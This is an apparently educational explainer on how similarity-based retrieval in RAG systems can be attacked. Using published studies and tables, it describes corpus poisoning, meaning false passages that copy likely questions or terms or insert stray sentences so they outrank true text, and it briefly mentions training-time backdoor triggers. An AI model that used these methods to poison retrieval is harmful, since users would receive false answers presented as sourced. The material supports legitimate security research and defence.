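# Semantic-similarity retrieval as an attack surface

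## How retrieval by similarity works

Semantic search finds text by its meaning rather than its exact wording. The system converts each text in a collection into a list of numbers, converts the user's question into a list of the same length, and returns the texts whose numbers are closest to the question's. Organisations use it to search their own documents, and since 2020 it has become a common way to supply language models with material to answer from. Anyone who can get a text into the collection can compete for a place in the results, and some people write texts only to do so. The ranking step is therefore an attack surface, a point where an outsider can influence what the system does.

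### One question, from corpus to ranking

*Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz et al., 2020) uses the example question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?", which is answered by a sentence about Sala Baker, the actor who played the villain Sauron. The paper's system, DPR, is old for the field, but newer systems keep its basic design, so following the question through DPR also shows broadly how they work.

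Most of the processing happens before anyone asks a question. Karpukhin and colleagues cut the articles in the December 2018 English Wikipedia into blocks of 100 words and put the article's title in front of each block. This produced a corpus (the whole collection a system searches) of 21,015,324 passages (the units it stores, scores and retrieves). A neural network called an encoder then took about 8.8 hours on eight graphics processors to turn every passage into an embedding, here a vector of 768 numbers. The encoder had been trained so that a passage's embedding is close to those of the questions it answers.

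Passage sizes vary widely. *PARSER* (2026), a study of language-model agents working through long documents, uses passages of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) splits patients' notes into passages of 4,000 characters that overlap by 400, so a sentence cut off in one passage may appear whole in the next. All these systems rank individual passages rather than whole pages, so a single paragraph can be retrieved regardless of what surrounds it. Some language models can now take in millions of tokens, but splitting is still necessary because, as *ChunkRank* (2026) points out, cost rises with length and models use long inputs unevenly.

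When a question arrives, the system encodes it too. DPR has a separate encoder for questions, while many other systems use one encoder for both questions and passages. The system then scores the similarity between the question's embedding and each passage's embedding, and returns the *k* highest-scoring passages. In DPR, *k* ranged from 20 to 100. The agent in *PARSER* gets three passages per search and can search again with a new query if they aren't enough. A system that ranks passages this way is called a dense retriever.

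The top-*k* rule ranks passages only against each other, so the system returns *k* passages even if every passage in the corpus matches the question badly. A newly added passage therefore only has to score higher than the passage currently in place *k*, even if its own match is poor. This is easier for an obscure question than for one that thousands of passages address.

### Dot product and cosine

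Two formulas for the score dominate. Write **q** for the question's embedding, **p** for the passage's, and θ for the angle between them. The dot product multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the results:

$$s_{\text{dot}}(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{p}) = \sum_{i} q_i p_i = \|\mathbf{q}\|\,\|\mathbf{p}\|\cos\theta$$

Cosine similarity divides the lengths out, so that only the angle remains:

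$$s_{\cos}(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{p}) = \frac{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{p}}{\|\mathbf{q}\|\,\|\mathbf{p}\|} = \cos\theta$$

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, traces retrieval by similarity to the vector space model of 1975, which represented texts by weighted word counts and ranked them by cosine similarity. Newer systems obtain the vectors from neural networks, but they still use similarity as a proxy for relevance, which no formula measures directly.

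Dot product and cosine similarity can rank the same passages differently. Suppose the question's vector is **q** = (1, 0), and the corpus holds passage A at (2, 2) and passage B at (1, 0). By dot product, A ranks first with a score of 2 to B's 1. By cosine, B ranks first with a score of 1 to A's 0.71. A scores higher by dot product because its vector is longer, even though B points in the same direction as **q**. In *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?*, Feng and Watanabe (2026) state the general rule that, for a fixed question, only the length of the passage's vector can make the rankings differ, because the question's own length multiplies every dot product by the same amount.

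Many current systems avoid the issue by scaling every embedding to length 1, which makes the dot product equal to the cosine. The baseline in *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026) does this with BGE-M3, an openly available encoder whose embeddings have 1,024 numbers. For such vectors the squared distance between question and passage is 2 − 2cos θ, so the closest passage is also the highest-scoring one. DPR kept the lengths, which can carry information. When Feng and Watanabe trained the encoder Contriever in a way that preserved the length of passage embeddings, its ranking quality was 33.4 with the dot product and 27.3 with cosine. An attacker's text that ranks highly because its vector is long loses that advantage in a system that scores by cosine.

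Comparing the question with every passage would be slow, requiring some 16 billion multiplications per question for DPR's corpus. Vector databases therefore use approximate nearest-neighbour search, most often with an index called HNSW, which links embeddings into a layered graph. *VectorMaton* (2026) describes a bottom layer that holds every vector with links to its near neighbours, and higher layers that each hold fewer vectors with longer links. A search starts at the top, moves repeatedly to a neighbour closer to the question, drops a layer when no neighbour is closer, and gathers its candidates at the bottom. With an index of this type, DPR handled 995 questions per second and returned 100 passages for each. Approximate search sometimes misses a passage that belongs in the results. Engineers track this with recall@*k*, which *When More Cores Hurts* (2026) defines as the fraction of the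 true *k* nearest neighbours that the search returns.

### Reranking and answering

An encoder has to process the question and the passage separately, because a corpus of 21 million passages must be encoded before any question is asked. The network therefore never processes words from the question and the passage together. A reranker is a slower model that reads the two together and gives the pair a new score. *Sparse, Dense, and Attentional Representations for Text Retrieval* (2020) compared both kinds of model on lists of 200 candidate passages and found that reading the question and passage together worked substantially better. Running a reranker over the whole corpus for each question would take too long, so systems that have one apply it to the first few dozen or few hundred results.

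Because a reranker receives only the passages that the similarity search selects, it can move a bad passage down the list but can't recover a good one that the search left out. Some systems have no reranker.

The surviving passages go to a language model, which writes the answer. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave this arrangement its name, usually shortened to RAG. They used DPR's retriever on the same Wikipedia snapshot and joined each retrieved passage to the question as a single input for BART, a text-generating model with 400 million parameters. One version of their system computed the probability of an answer *y* as

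$$P(y \mid q) \approx \sum_{p \,\in\, \text{top-}k} P(p \mid q)\, P(y \mid q, p), \qquad P(p \mid q) \propto e^{\,s_{\text{dot}}(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{p})}$$

In this design, a high similarity score both gets a passage into the top *k* and gives it more weight in the answer. The standard form today is simpler. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on RAG and defences against them, gives it as *y* = *F*(*q*, *R*, *P*), where the model *F* receives the question *q*, the set of retrieved passages *R* and the operator's instructions *P*. Text from the corpus and instructions from the operator reach the model as parts of one input.

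Lewis and colleagues counted it as an advantage that an operator can update the system's information by replacing the corpus, without retraining. The same property makes the corpus worth attacking, because anyone who can write to it has some influence over the answers.

### Ranking by shared words

Before dense retrievers, search systems mostly ranked by the words that question and text have in common, and a great many still do. This is lexical retrieval, and its usual formula is BM25. In the version that Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Terms*, set out, a passage *p* earns points for each term *t* that it shares with the question:

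$$\text{BM25}(q,p)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{IDF}(t)\,\frac{f(t,p)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,p)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|p|}{\text{avg}}\right)}, \qquad \text{IDF}(t)=\log\frac{N-n(t)+0.5}{n(t)+0.5}$$

Here *f*(*t*, *p*) is the number of times the term occurs in the passage, |*p*| is the passage's length, avg is the average length, *N* is the number of passages in the corpus, and *n*(*t*) is the number that contain the term.

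BM25 gives the most weight to rare words. In a corpus of a million passages, a term that occurs in only ten of them has an IDF of about 11.5 (with natural logarithms), and a term that occurs in half of them has an IDF of zero. Each repetition of a word within a passage adds less to the score than the one before. With *k*₁ at 1.5, the default in the health-records benchmark, one occurrence in a passage of average length multiplies the IDF by 1, two occurrences by 1.43 and ten by 2.17, and the factor never exceeds 2.5. The parameter *b* lowers the scores of long passages, because they contain more words of every sort.

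BM25 scores a passage only on the question's words that it contains. The Sala Baker sentence has "villain" where the question has "bad guy", so it scores for the film's title, which many other passages also mention, but not for the part that makes it an answer. Handling synonyms and paraphrases was the main argument for dense retrieval. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, Karpukhin and colleagues found a passage containing the answer among the top 20 for 78.4% of questions with DPR and 59.1% with BM25. On another set, SQuAD, BM25 did better, by 68.8% to 63.2%. They suspected that this was partly because the question writers had the passage in front of them and reused its words.

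Those figures are for a 2020 encoder, but newer encoders haven't made BM25 obsolete. Clavié and colleagues call it surprisingly competitive and cite LIMIT, a benchmark built to expose the limits of representing a text with one vector. On LIMIT, BM25 finds over 95% of the relevant texts within its top 20, while the best single-vector models find under 10%. An operator can also combine BM25 and dense scores. Karpukhin and colleagues tried a weighted sum, which helped on some datasets and hurt on others. Both scores matter for security because they depend on the words of the passage, which its writer chooses.

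### What the attacker can do

The attacker in most of this research has modest powers. Tran and colleagues describe someone who can insert documents into the corpus but can't read or delete what is already there. This might be someone who publishes a web page, edits a wiki, posts a product review, emails someone whose inbox an assistant searches, or adds a file to a shared folder. The attacker can't change the encoder, the ranking formula, the language model or the operator's instructions. The system splits and encodes the attacker's text in the same way as every other document.

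An adversarial passage is one that someone writes or alters so that it ranks higher than its content merits. Corpus poisoning means adding such passages to a corpus without changing the retriever. Tran and colleagues also cover attackers who tamper with a model during training so that a secret phrase triggers behavior they planted. This requires access that someone who only posts text doesn't have.

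Attackers with the same ability to insert text can differ a lot in what they know. An attacker with white-box access can read a model's internal parameters, and so can compute exactly how a change of wording would move a passage's embedding. An attacker with black-box access can at most send queries and see the outputs. Outsiders can often get white-box access to an encoder, because developers publish many encoders for anyone to download, and an attacker who knows or guesses which one a service runs can study a copy. (The survey's definition of white-box access also includes the ability to modify the model, but modifying a copy doesn't affect the deployed system.) Some attackers fall between these two cases, such as one who works on a similar encoder and hopes the result carries over, or one who can obtain embeddings through a paid interface without seeing the parameters.

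An attacker's access can also differ between parts of the pipeline. The attacker may have a full copy of the encoder while the language model that writes the answers is a closed commercial service. Describing an attack on RAG as "white-box" is therefore incomplete without saying which model the attacker could inspect.

### Two measures of success

To succeed, an adversarial passage must be retrieved and then change the answer. The retrieval success rate is the share of queries for which an adversarial passage appears in the top *k* results, and the answer success rate is the share for which the system gives the answer the attacker wanted. For example, if an attacker targets 100 queries, gets a passage into the top five for 90 of them, and gets the language model to repeat the false claim for 54, the retrieval success rate is 90% and the answer success rate is 54%.

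Even without an attack, a system can retrieve the right passage and answer wrongly, or answer correctly when retrieval fails. DPR placed a passage with the right answer in the top 20 for 78.4% of the Natural Questions set, but the full system, which could use up to 100 passages, produced an exactly matching answer for only 41.5%. For questions where none of the retrieved passages contained the correct answer, the system of Lewis and colleagues still got 11.8% right, using what its parameters had stored in training. A model that retrieves a false passage may therefore already have the right answer from training.

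Retrieval success can only stay level or rise as *k* grows, so a figure reported without its *k* is hard to interpret or compare across papers. Answer success needs a baseline, because a language model sometimes gives the attacker's preferred answer even without an attack, and only the increase over the clean-corpus rate can be attributed to the attack. Papers often report an "attack success rate" without specifying whether it measures retrieval or answers. In the poisoning benchmarks that Tran and colleagues tabulate, the term refers to the generated answer, while precision, recall and similar measures describe retrieval.

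## Why a similarity score does not measure truth, trust or intent

A dense retriever computes its score only from the text of the question and the passage. If two people submit identical passages, both copies get the same score for any given question, even if one person is a hospital pharmacist and the other wants to cause harm. The writer's track record, the passage's date and the number of independent sources that agree with it can affect the score only if someone writes them into the text.

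Dense Passage Retrieval (DPR) puts each article's title in front of its passages, and an operator could add the publisher's name in the same way. But whoever supplies the text can add a false label, such as "reviewed by the Ministry of Health", as easily as a true one. Such a label is informative only if the operator checks it and attaches it somewhere the author can't edit, and then the trust comes from the operator's check rather than from the similarity score.

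This argument proves that the score can't separate identical texts, but true and false passages are rarely identical. Careful writers may use different wording from careless ones, and an encoder could learn the difference. Many encoders also start out as language models, which absorb a good deal of factual knowledge in training, so a false statement might score slightly lower than a true one. Whether the score carries some information about truth is therefore an empirical question. The argument guarantees only that an attacker can copy whatever wording scores well.

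*Fact or Facsimile?* (Wu, Zeng and Ding, 2025) tested how much factual knowledge is usable in encoders and rerankers built from large language models. Each test item had an opening text and four continuations, one true and three with a single altered detail, such as "Wireless Bill" in place of "Telegraph Bill". The query was the opening text plus an instruction to find the factually correct continuation. The retrievers' accuracy was mostly between 25% and 35%, where guessing would give 25%. The language models they were built from scored 60% to 70%.

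That comparison is uneven because Wu and colleagues scored the language models by how probable each continuation was after the opening, which is the task those models train on, but scored the retrievers by cosine similarity. Part of the gap may come from the scoring method rather than lost knowledge. The retrievers' near-chance result still matters, because search systems use them to rank by similarity.

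In a follow-up test, Wu and colleagues added 996 continuations from other questions to each question's four candidates. The accuracy of the best retriever, SFR-Embedding-Mistral, fell from 33.3% to 26.6%. It kept four fifths of its correct choices, whereas a random pick from 1,000 candidates would be right 0.1% of the time. The encoder was therefore very good at rejecting text about other subjects, although Wu and colleagues present the drop as a weakness. It was close to useless at choosing among four statements about the same subject.

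The study tested facts and did not test style, so an encoder might still respond to the tone of reliable sources. But an attacker can imitate that tone, and this usually takes less effort than being reliable.

### What the encoder learns in training

Encoders learn what counts as close through contrastive training. For each question *q*, the training data supply a positive passage *p*⁺, which should score high, and several negative passages *p*⁻, which should score low. The training program then adjusts the encoder to reduce a loss, usually of this form:

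$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\,s(q,p^+)/\tau}}{e^{\,s(q,p^+)/\tau} + \sum_{j} e^{\,s(q,p^-_j)/\tau}}$$

Here *s* is the similarity score, and the constant τ, the temperature, sets how much small differences in score count. The fraction is the positive passage's share of the total. Suppose τ is 1, the positive scores 2, and two negatives score 1 and 0. The positive's share is then 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. If training raises the positive's score to 3, its share rises to 0.84 and the loss falls to 0.17. Training can reduce the loss only by raising the positive's score or lowering the negatives' scores.

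Truth can therefore affect the encoder only through the choice of positives and negatives. Many retrievers train on MS MARCO, a large collection of real search queries with passages that people labelled as relevant. The labels record whether a passage fits the query, not whether its claims are correct. The version of the encoder Contriever that is trained without human labels takes its positive pairs from segments of the same document and its negatives from other texts in the same training batch. For this purpose, a document full of false claims supplies positive pairs as good as those from an accurate one.

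The choice of negatives matters just as much. Negatives from the same batch are nearly always about something else, so the encoder can reach a very low loss by learning to recognise topics. A question about a drug's dose will have negatives about football or tax law, and seldom the correct passage with the wrong number in it, so training does little to separate the right dose from the wrong one.

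Contrastive training commonly ignores truth, but it does not have to. *REPAIR* (2026), a method for scientific search, adds negatives that contradict the positive passage on a fact. *Boosting Data Utilization for Multilingual Dense Retrieval* (2025) has a language model grade candidate passages from 0 to 2 for factual accuracy, to find passages wrongly treated as negatives in the training data. However, such checks cover only the claims in the training data, and the grading prompt relies on a standard answer where one exists. The encoder has no standard answer for a new claim about a product launched last week.

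### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the tap water in Norvale, an imaginary town, is contaminated, and someone asks, "Is Norvale tap water safe to drink?" In the invented vectors below, the first number stands for the subject, the second for the question's wording, and the third for whether the text claims the water is safe. The individual numbers in a real embedding don't have such clear meanings.

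| Text | Vector | Cosine with the question |
|---|---|---|
| The question | (4, 3, 0) | |
| True: "Norvale tap water is not safe to drink." | (4, 3, −1) | 0.98 |
| False: "Norvale tap water is safe to drink." | (4, 3, 1) | 0.98 |
| True: "Residents should boil whatever comes out of the kitchen pipes." | (4, 0, −1) | 0.78 |

The false passage scores the same as the true passage that shares its wording, and both score higher than the boiling advice, which is true but worded differently. If the system returns only two passages, the reader never sees the boiling advice. The first true passage is also more similar to the false passage that contradicts it (0.92) than to the boiling advice that agrees with it (0.81).

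An encoder that responds more strongly to "not" would not break the tie. Suppose the third number becomes −3 in the true passages and 3 in the false one. The passages that share the question's wording still tie, now at 0.86, because they address the question equally well and nothing in the question indicates which answer is right.

A leading question breaks the tie in favor of the false passage. If "Why is Norvale tap water safe to drink?" has the vector (4, 3, 0.5), the false original passage scores 0.995 and the true one with the same wording scores 0.956. With the encoder that is more sensitive to negation, the gap widens to 0.90 against 0.80. Greater sensitivity to what a passage claims makes the ranking follow the searcher's assumption, which is wrong here.

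### Tests with contradictory passages

Real encoders show much the same pattern. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine embedding models scored the negation as more similar than the paraphrase, and the ninth scored them equally. One model, gte-base, gave the paraphrase a cosine similarity of 0.82 and the negation 0.94.

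That example is worse than average. In a larger set of sentence pairs that people had rated as nearly equivalent, the models placed the paraphrase closer to the original sentence than the negation in 77% of cases. For pairs rated one step less similar, the negation was closer about half the time. So the embeddings reflect negation, but a moderate change of wording can move an embedding as far as reversing the meaning does.

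Embedding search also struggles to distinguish documents that differ mainly in their numbers. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) tested it on groups of four documents that shared nearly all their words but gave different values, such as the concentration at which a cancer drug inhibits its target. The documents within a group had an average cosine similarity of 0.977, and the search ranked the right one first 20% of the time, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. The benchmark has only 40 documents, so the shortfall means little.

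Negation has the longest record of testing in search. *NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) contains 2,556 pairs of passages that differ by a negation. In one passage, stainless steel replaced nickel in coins everywhere except the United States and Canada, while in the edited version it replaced nickel there too. For each passage, crowd workers wrote a question that only that passage answers. A retriever gets credit for a pair only if it ranks the right passage first for both questions, so random ranking scores 25%.

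No dense retriever in the 2023 tests got above 12%, and DPR got 6.8%. The scoring rule explains why these scores are so far below chance; they don't show that the encoders reverse the meaning of negation. A retriever that ignores the negation tends to rank the same passage first for both questions, which always fails the pair. A random ranker puts the same passage first only half the time. The word-matching method TF-IDF, a relative of BM25, scored 2% because the question writers weren't allowed to use any word that appeared in only one of the two passages.

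Two years later, *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment and added newer models. The newer dense retrievers scored between 6.8% and 39.0%, and only GritLM-7B beat random ranking. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large scored 22.6%. Models that read the question and both passages together did much better. The language model o3-mini, which stronger models have since overtaken, scored 77.3% as a reranker. The text therefore contained the information needed to tell the passages apart, but the dense retrievers mostly failed to use it.

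Training one dense retriever on NevIR raised its NevIR score to about 50% but made it worse at ordinary search. It also stopped matching names exactly, so a query about one person could return passages about other well-known people. Stopping the training earlier reduced these problems but didn't eliminate them.

A 2026 biomedical study, *Negation is Not Semantic* (Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues), seems at first to offer the most dramatic evidence. It searched for abstracts that support or contradict scientific claims, using 188 test items, 64 of them contradictions. The measure was mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the position of the first correct result, so a perfect system scores 1. One system based on dense retrieval scored 0.023 on contradictions. According to the paper's abstract, the cause was embeddings in which negation had become indistinguishable.

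The paper's other results don't support that explanation. Dense retrieval followed by a filter for negation phrases scored 0.766 on contradictions. BM25 scored 0.750 with the same filter and 0.109 without it. The filter separated the good systems from the bad ones, whether they used embeddings or words. The system that scored 0.023 also ranked its candidates with a complicated formula, which Sahoo and colleagues suggest suppressed relevant contradictions. Their study is good evidence that similarity alone doesn't surface contradictions, but poor evidence that embeddings are worse at it than BM25.

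The largest and most recent comparison is CoverageBench-Negate, which Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues built from six existing datasets in *Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026). A language model rewrote the part of each document that supported a particular claim so that it supported the opposite, and left the rest unchanged. In one document, a child's white blood cell count "will return to normal" after an infection, and in the edited copy it "often remains elevated". This produced 63,372 pairs of original and edited documents. For the pairs in which both documents reached a retriever's top 1,000, the researchers checked which document scored higher for the original search topic.

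| Retriever | Original scored higher, all pairs | Original scored higher, edits under 2% of the text |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 68.8% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 56.0% | 58.1% |
| jina-embeddings-v5-text-small | 52.2% | 56.3% |

These encoders are current, and they ranked a document above its contradiction about half the time. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because a question about what happens to the blood count after an infection doesn't favour either answer. But it means that if an attacker copies a good document and reverses one claim, the copy starts out with nearly the same rank as the original.

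BM25 counts words and has no representation of what a sentence claims, so its higher figures don't show that it detects falsehood. More likely, the edits removed words that the original shared with the search topic. If so, an attacker who kept those words would not lower the text's score. The pairs, which a language model wrote, are also imperfect. Two people checked a sample of 120, and one judged the reversed claim a genuine contradiction in 90% of cases, the other in 78%.

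### Four biases toward surface features

*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) mostly kept the answer and changed the passage's form, unlike negation tests, which change the claim and keep the form nearly constant. The researchers started from Wikipedia articles in which annotators had marked facts as pairs of names joined by a relation, such as a video game and its publisher. They used templates to turn each fact into a question ("Who is the publisher of …?") and kept only facts that appeared in just one sentence of the article. For each test, they built two versions of a passage for each of 250 questions and compared the scores from six dense retrievers.

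| Bias | Version that scored higher | Version that scored lower |
|---|---|---|
| Short text | The answer sentence alone | The answer sentence followed by the rest of the article |
| Early position | The answer sentence at the start | The same sentence at the end |
| Literal match | The name as the question spells it | Another name for the same person or thing |
| Repetition | The answer plus two sentences that repeat the name | The answer plus two sentences without it |

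Both versions contained the answer in all four tests, so a retriever that ranked only by whether a passage answers the question would have scored them equally. The paired *t*-statistic for each test is the average difference in score divided by its standard error. With 250 pairs, a value beyond about 2 is unlikely to be chance. For literal match, the statistic was 14.4 for Contriever after training on MS MARCO and 16.6 for another retriever, Dragon+. These values correspond to large average differences of about 0.9 and 1.05 standard deviations (*t* divided by the square root of 250). Repetition had the weakest effect of the four.

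Part of the explanation lies in how an encoder compresses a passage. Contriever averages the vectors of all the tokens in the text. As a simplification, suppose that a passage has nine sentences of equal length, that the answer sentence alone would score 0.9 and that each of the other eight would score 0.1. The dot product for the whole passage is then

$$\tfrac{1}{9}(0.9) + \tfrac{8}{9}(0.1) \approx 0.19$$

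A single sentence that names the right subject but doesn't answer the question might score 0.7 and would easily rank first. In a real encoder, the sentences influence one another before the averaging. The two versions of Contriever in the study use an average, while the other four retrievers take their embedding from a special summary token. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that both designs dilute the answer when unrelated text surrounds it.

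A separate experiment tested whether including the answer affects a passage's score. The two passages differed only in their opening sentences, which both named the subject, but only one gave the answer. The Dragon retrievers scored the passage with the answer clearly higher, while the version of Contriever trained without human labels tended to score it lower. Where the answer did raise the score, its effect was often smaller than that of the surface features.

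The best-known result comes from a test that combined the biases. One passage repeated the subject's name twice and then added a sentence that mentioned it without answering the question. The other contained the answer between two copies of the same four unrelated sentences. The retriever succeeded if it gave the passage with the answer the higher score. Fayyaz and colleagues added two models for this test: ColBERTv2, which keeps a vector for every token, and ReasonIR-8B, a 2025 encoder trained for questions that require reasoning.

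| Retriever | Pairs in which the passage with the answer scored higher |
|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.4% |
| RetroMAE (MS MARCO) | 0.4% |
| Contriever (MS MARCO) | 0.8% |
| Dragon RoBERTa | 0.8% |
| Dragon+ | 1.2% |
| COCO-DR | 2.4% |
| ColBERTv2 | 7.6% |
| ReasonIR-8B | 8.0% |

With 250 pairs, 0.4% is a single success and 8.0% is twenty. These numbers are easy to over-read because the passage with the answer was unusual. In the paper's example, the sentence naming a video game's publisher sits in the middle of text about a town in Nigeria, and a human skimming a list of results might pass over it too. The test shows that text without an answer can score higher than text that has one. It doesn't estimate how often this happens against an ordinary page about the game, which would keep to its subject and probably mention the name several times.

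The researchers also added a false answer to the biased passage, crediting the game to the wrong publisher. The six original retrievers scored this version above the diluted true passage in 98.8% to 100% of pairs. The true passage was as diluted as before, so the same caution applies.

Most of these encoders date from 2021 to 2023, and later evidence on the separate biases is thin. *Masking or Mitigating?* (Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) repeated the four tests with 200 pairs each and found a significant bias in 21 of 24 combinations of retriever and bias. The preference for short text was by far the strongest. Having a language model rewrite the question roughly halved the average effect but failed when several biases combined. The study used five of the original six retrievers plus ColBERTv2, so it confirms the earlier result but doesn't show whether it holds for newer encoders.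 ReasonIR-8B is the only encoder built on a large language model in either study, and it was run only on the combined test. Its 8.0% suggests that a larger and newer model doesn't remove the problem, but one model in one extreme test isn't enough to establish this.

### What the searcher wants and what the author is doing

A searcher's purpose affects the score only as far as the words of the query express it. Suppose a fraud investigator looking for warning signs and a fraudster looking for a template both type "how do fake charity appeals work". Their queries get the same embedding and, unless the system adds information about the user, retrieve the same passages.

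A retriever can miss the searcher's purpose even when the question spells it out. Van den Elsen and colleagues use the example "What other flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands?" A passage about Dutch tulips matches most of the question's words and its general subject, but the searcher wants to read about other flowers. Another group built the ExcluIR benchmark for such questions. When van den Elsen and colleagues trained a dense retriever on either ExcluIR or NevIR, it didn't improve on the other, so learning to handle "not" in a passage apparently doesn't carry over to handling "besides" in a question.

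A similarity score can't distinguish a lie from an honest mistake, because the two can consist of the same words. It also doesn't reliably separate a false claim from an article that quotes the claim to refute it. A help page may open with a customer's question to show readers they have found the right place, but an attacker may also copy a likely question into a passage to get it retrieved. Telling these cases apart usually takes evidence from outside the passage, such as who posted it, what else that account has posted and whether the text changed shortly before people began asking about the subject.

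### Whose job it is to check

A defender of similarity search can reply that none of this is a defect, because relevance was never meant to certify truth. A library catalogue lists books by subject, and readers judge them for themselves. Someone studying a health scare needs the false claims as well as the corrections, and the systems that Sahoo and colleagues tested were explicitly meant to find evidence on both sides. Abrishamchian and colleagues go further and hold that a retriever should return what the corpus supports, even where this conflicts with what the model learned in training. For example, a company that changes its refund policy wants its search system to return the new policy, however often the old one appeared in the encoder's training data.

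The reply is convincing as a description of what encoders should do. A retriever that suppressed every statement its training data made improbable would hide new discoveries and recent changes in the world along with lies. But the reply assumes that another part of the system checks the retrieved text, and several common arrangements omit that check.

A similarity score's failure to measure truth matters more when the corpus is open. A library catalogue can ignore truth partly because librarians choose the books. The DPR experiments searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia, whose editors had already removed a good deal of nonsense. When the same ranking method runs over web pages, product reviews or incoming email, nobody has screened the text first, and the score doesn't screen it either.

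A false claim is also difficult to check when the evidence against it isn't retrieved. A reader can notice a conflict if one passage is false and four are sound, but not if false passages take all *k* places. Fayyaz and colleagues warn that enough biased documents could fill the results. The score doesn't measure whether passages disagree or are independent, so five copies of one claim can look like five relevant sources.

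A searcher can get dangerous advice from a relevant, correct page if a later step drops its context. Weller and colleagues show a Google result for a query about seizures that listed actions including holding the person down and putting something in their mouth. The list came from a University of Utah health page that told readers not to do these things.

The division of labour is weakest when the reader is a language model told to answer from whatever it receives. In the original RAG design of Lewis and colleagues, a passage's similarity score also set its weight in the answer, so a measure of relevance directly influenced what the system asserted. Later designs mostly drop that formula but often still rest on the assumption that whatever the retriever returns is "both relevant *and* reliable", as Wu and colleagues put it. GPT-4o answered 93.6% of questions correctly when Fayyaz and colleagues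 gave it the passage with the true answer. It did worse with the false passage that the retrievers had ranked higher than it did with no passage.

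## Attacks written in ordinary language

An attacker who knows only that a system ranks by similarity can often predict which texts its encoder will score highly. Few texts are more similar to a question than the question itself, so the attacker writes a question that a user is likely to ask and puts a false claim next to it. The result reads as ordinary prose and takes seconds to write.

### Copying the question

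Before dense retrieval, website owners used a similar attack called keyword stuffing, filling pages with popular search terms to climb the rankings of early search engines. BM25 limits the gain from repeating a term, but dense retrievers have no such rule built into the score.

A rough calculation shows when copying should help. Suppose an encoder simply averages the vectors of a text's words, and a ten-word question would score 1 against itself. A 30-word false claim about the right subject might score 0.6 on its own. With the question in front, the passage scores

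$$\frac{10 \times 1 + 30 \times 0.6}{40} = 0.70$$

An unrelated 60-word passage that would score 0.1 alone would score only 0.23 with one copy of the question added, and 0.40 with three. By this arithmetic, one copy is enough to lift a text already on the subject above close competitors, while unrelated text needs several. Real encoders are more complicated, but the measured results follow the same pattern.

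### Making unrelated text rank

Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, tested how far such tricks go when the text has nothing to do with the question. They used the 8.8 million web passages of MS MARCO and added one adversarial passage at a time, made in one of three ways:

- Query injection copies the whole question into an unrelated passage.
- Keyword injection copies only the question's main terms.
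- Sentence injection works the other way round, taking a relevant passage and inserting an unrelated sentence, which could be an advertisement or a lie.

The table gives the percentage of trials in which the adversarial passage, with the added text at its start, reached the top five.

| Model | Question, once | Question, three times | Key terms, three times | Unrelated sentence in a relevant passage |
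|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Retrievers* | | | | |
| BGE-base | 1.6 | 42.9 | 19.4 | 34.2 |
| BGE-large | 1.4 | 34.0 | 15.1 | 56.3 |
| E5, with supervised training | 0.0 | 46.8 | 31.8 | 66.4 |
| E5, without it | 18.4 | 37.5 | 13.2 | 33.2 |
| Arctic-base | 4.3 | 42.5 | 24.7 | 56.1 |
| *Rerankers* | | | | |
| MiniLM | 36.9 | 50.9 | 37.9 | 62.5 |
| MonoT5-base | 26.6 | 61.2 | 42.5 | 57.3 |
| MonoT5-large | 25.6 | 57.1 | 31.8 | 42.1 |
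| RankT5-base | 8.5 | 42.5 | 34.6 | 74.4 |

For most of the retrievers, adding one copy of the question to an unrelated passage helped it little, but adding three helped a lot. Passages of randomly scrambled words did even better than real ones, reaching the top five in 53% to 75% of trials with three copies, perhaps because a meaningless text has no subject of its own to compete with the question. Copying was also far more effective on passages that already ranked high. When Tamber and Lin added the question once to passages that BGE-large had ranked fifth, 54.6% of them moved to first place, but the same change never put a random passage first.

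Reranking does not remedy this attack. A single copy of the question fooled the four rerankers more easily than most of the retrievers, even though a reranker reads the question and the passage together and might be expected to detect a passage that repeats the question without answering it. The comparison isn't quite even, because each reranker ordered the adversarial passage among 100 candidates selected by BM25, while the retrievers ranked it against the whole corpus.

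Rerankers did especially badly when the query was a statement to be checked. On Climate-FEVER, a collection of claims about the climate, MonoT5-large ranked a random passage first in 98.9% of trials after one copy of the claim was added to it. On SciFact, which uses scientific claims, the figure was 85.2%. A passage that copies a claim also asserts it, which may be why it looks like evidence.

Tamber and Lin also tested two language models as judges, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1 8B, which graded each passage's relevance from 0 to 3. Copied questions hardly affected the grades. GPT-4o gave a 2 or 3 to almost none of the passages containing them, and Llama-3.1 to fewer than 5%. Sentence injection worked much better. When a relevant passage began with an unrelated sentence, GPT-4o still gave it the top grade in 53.2% of trials and Llama-3.1 in 22.6%.

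GPT-4o gave at least a 2 in 97.9% of those trials, which is mostly correct. The grading instructions define a 2 as a passage whose answer may be unclear or "hidden amongst extraneous information", which fairly describes a good passage with a stray sentence in it, so only the 3s are clear mistakes. A stricter prompt that ruled out a 3 for passages with unrelated content cut the 3s to about 10%, averaged over several versions of the attack. It also made GPT-4o's grades for ordinary passages agree less with human assessors' grades.

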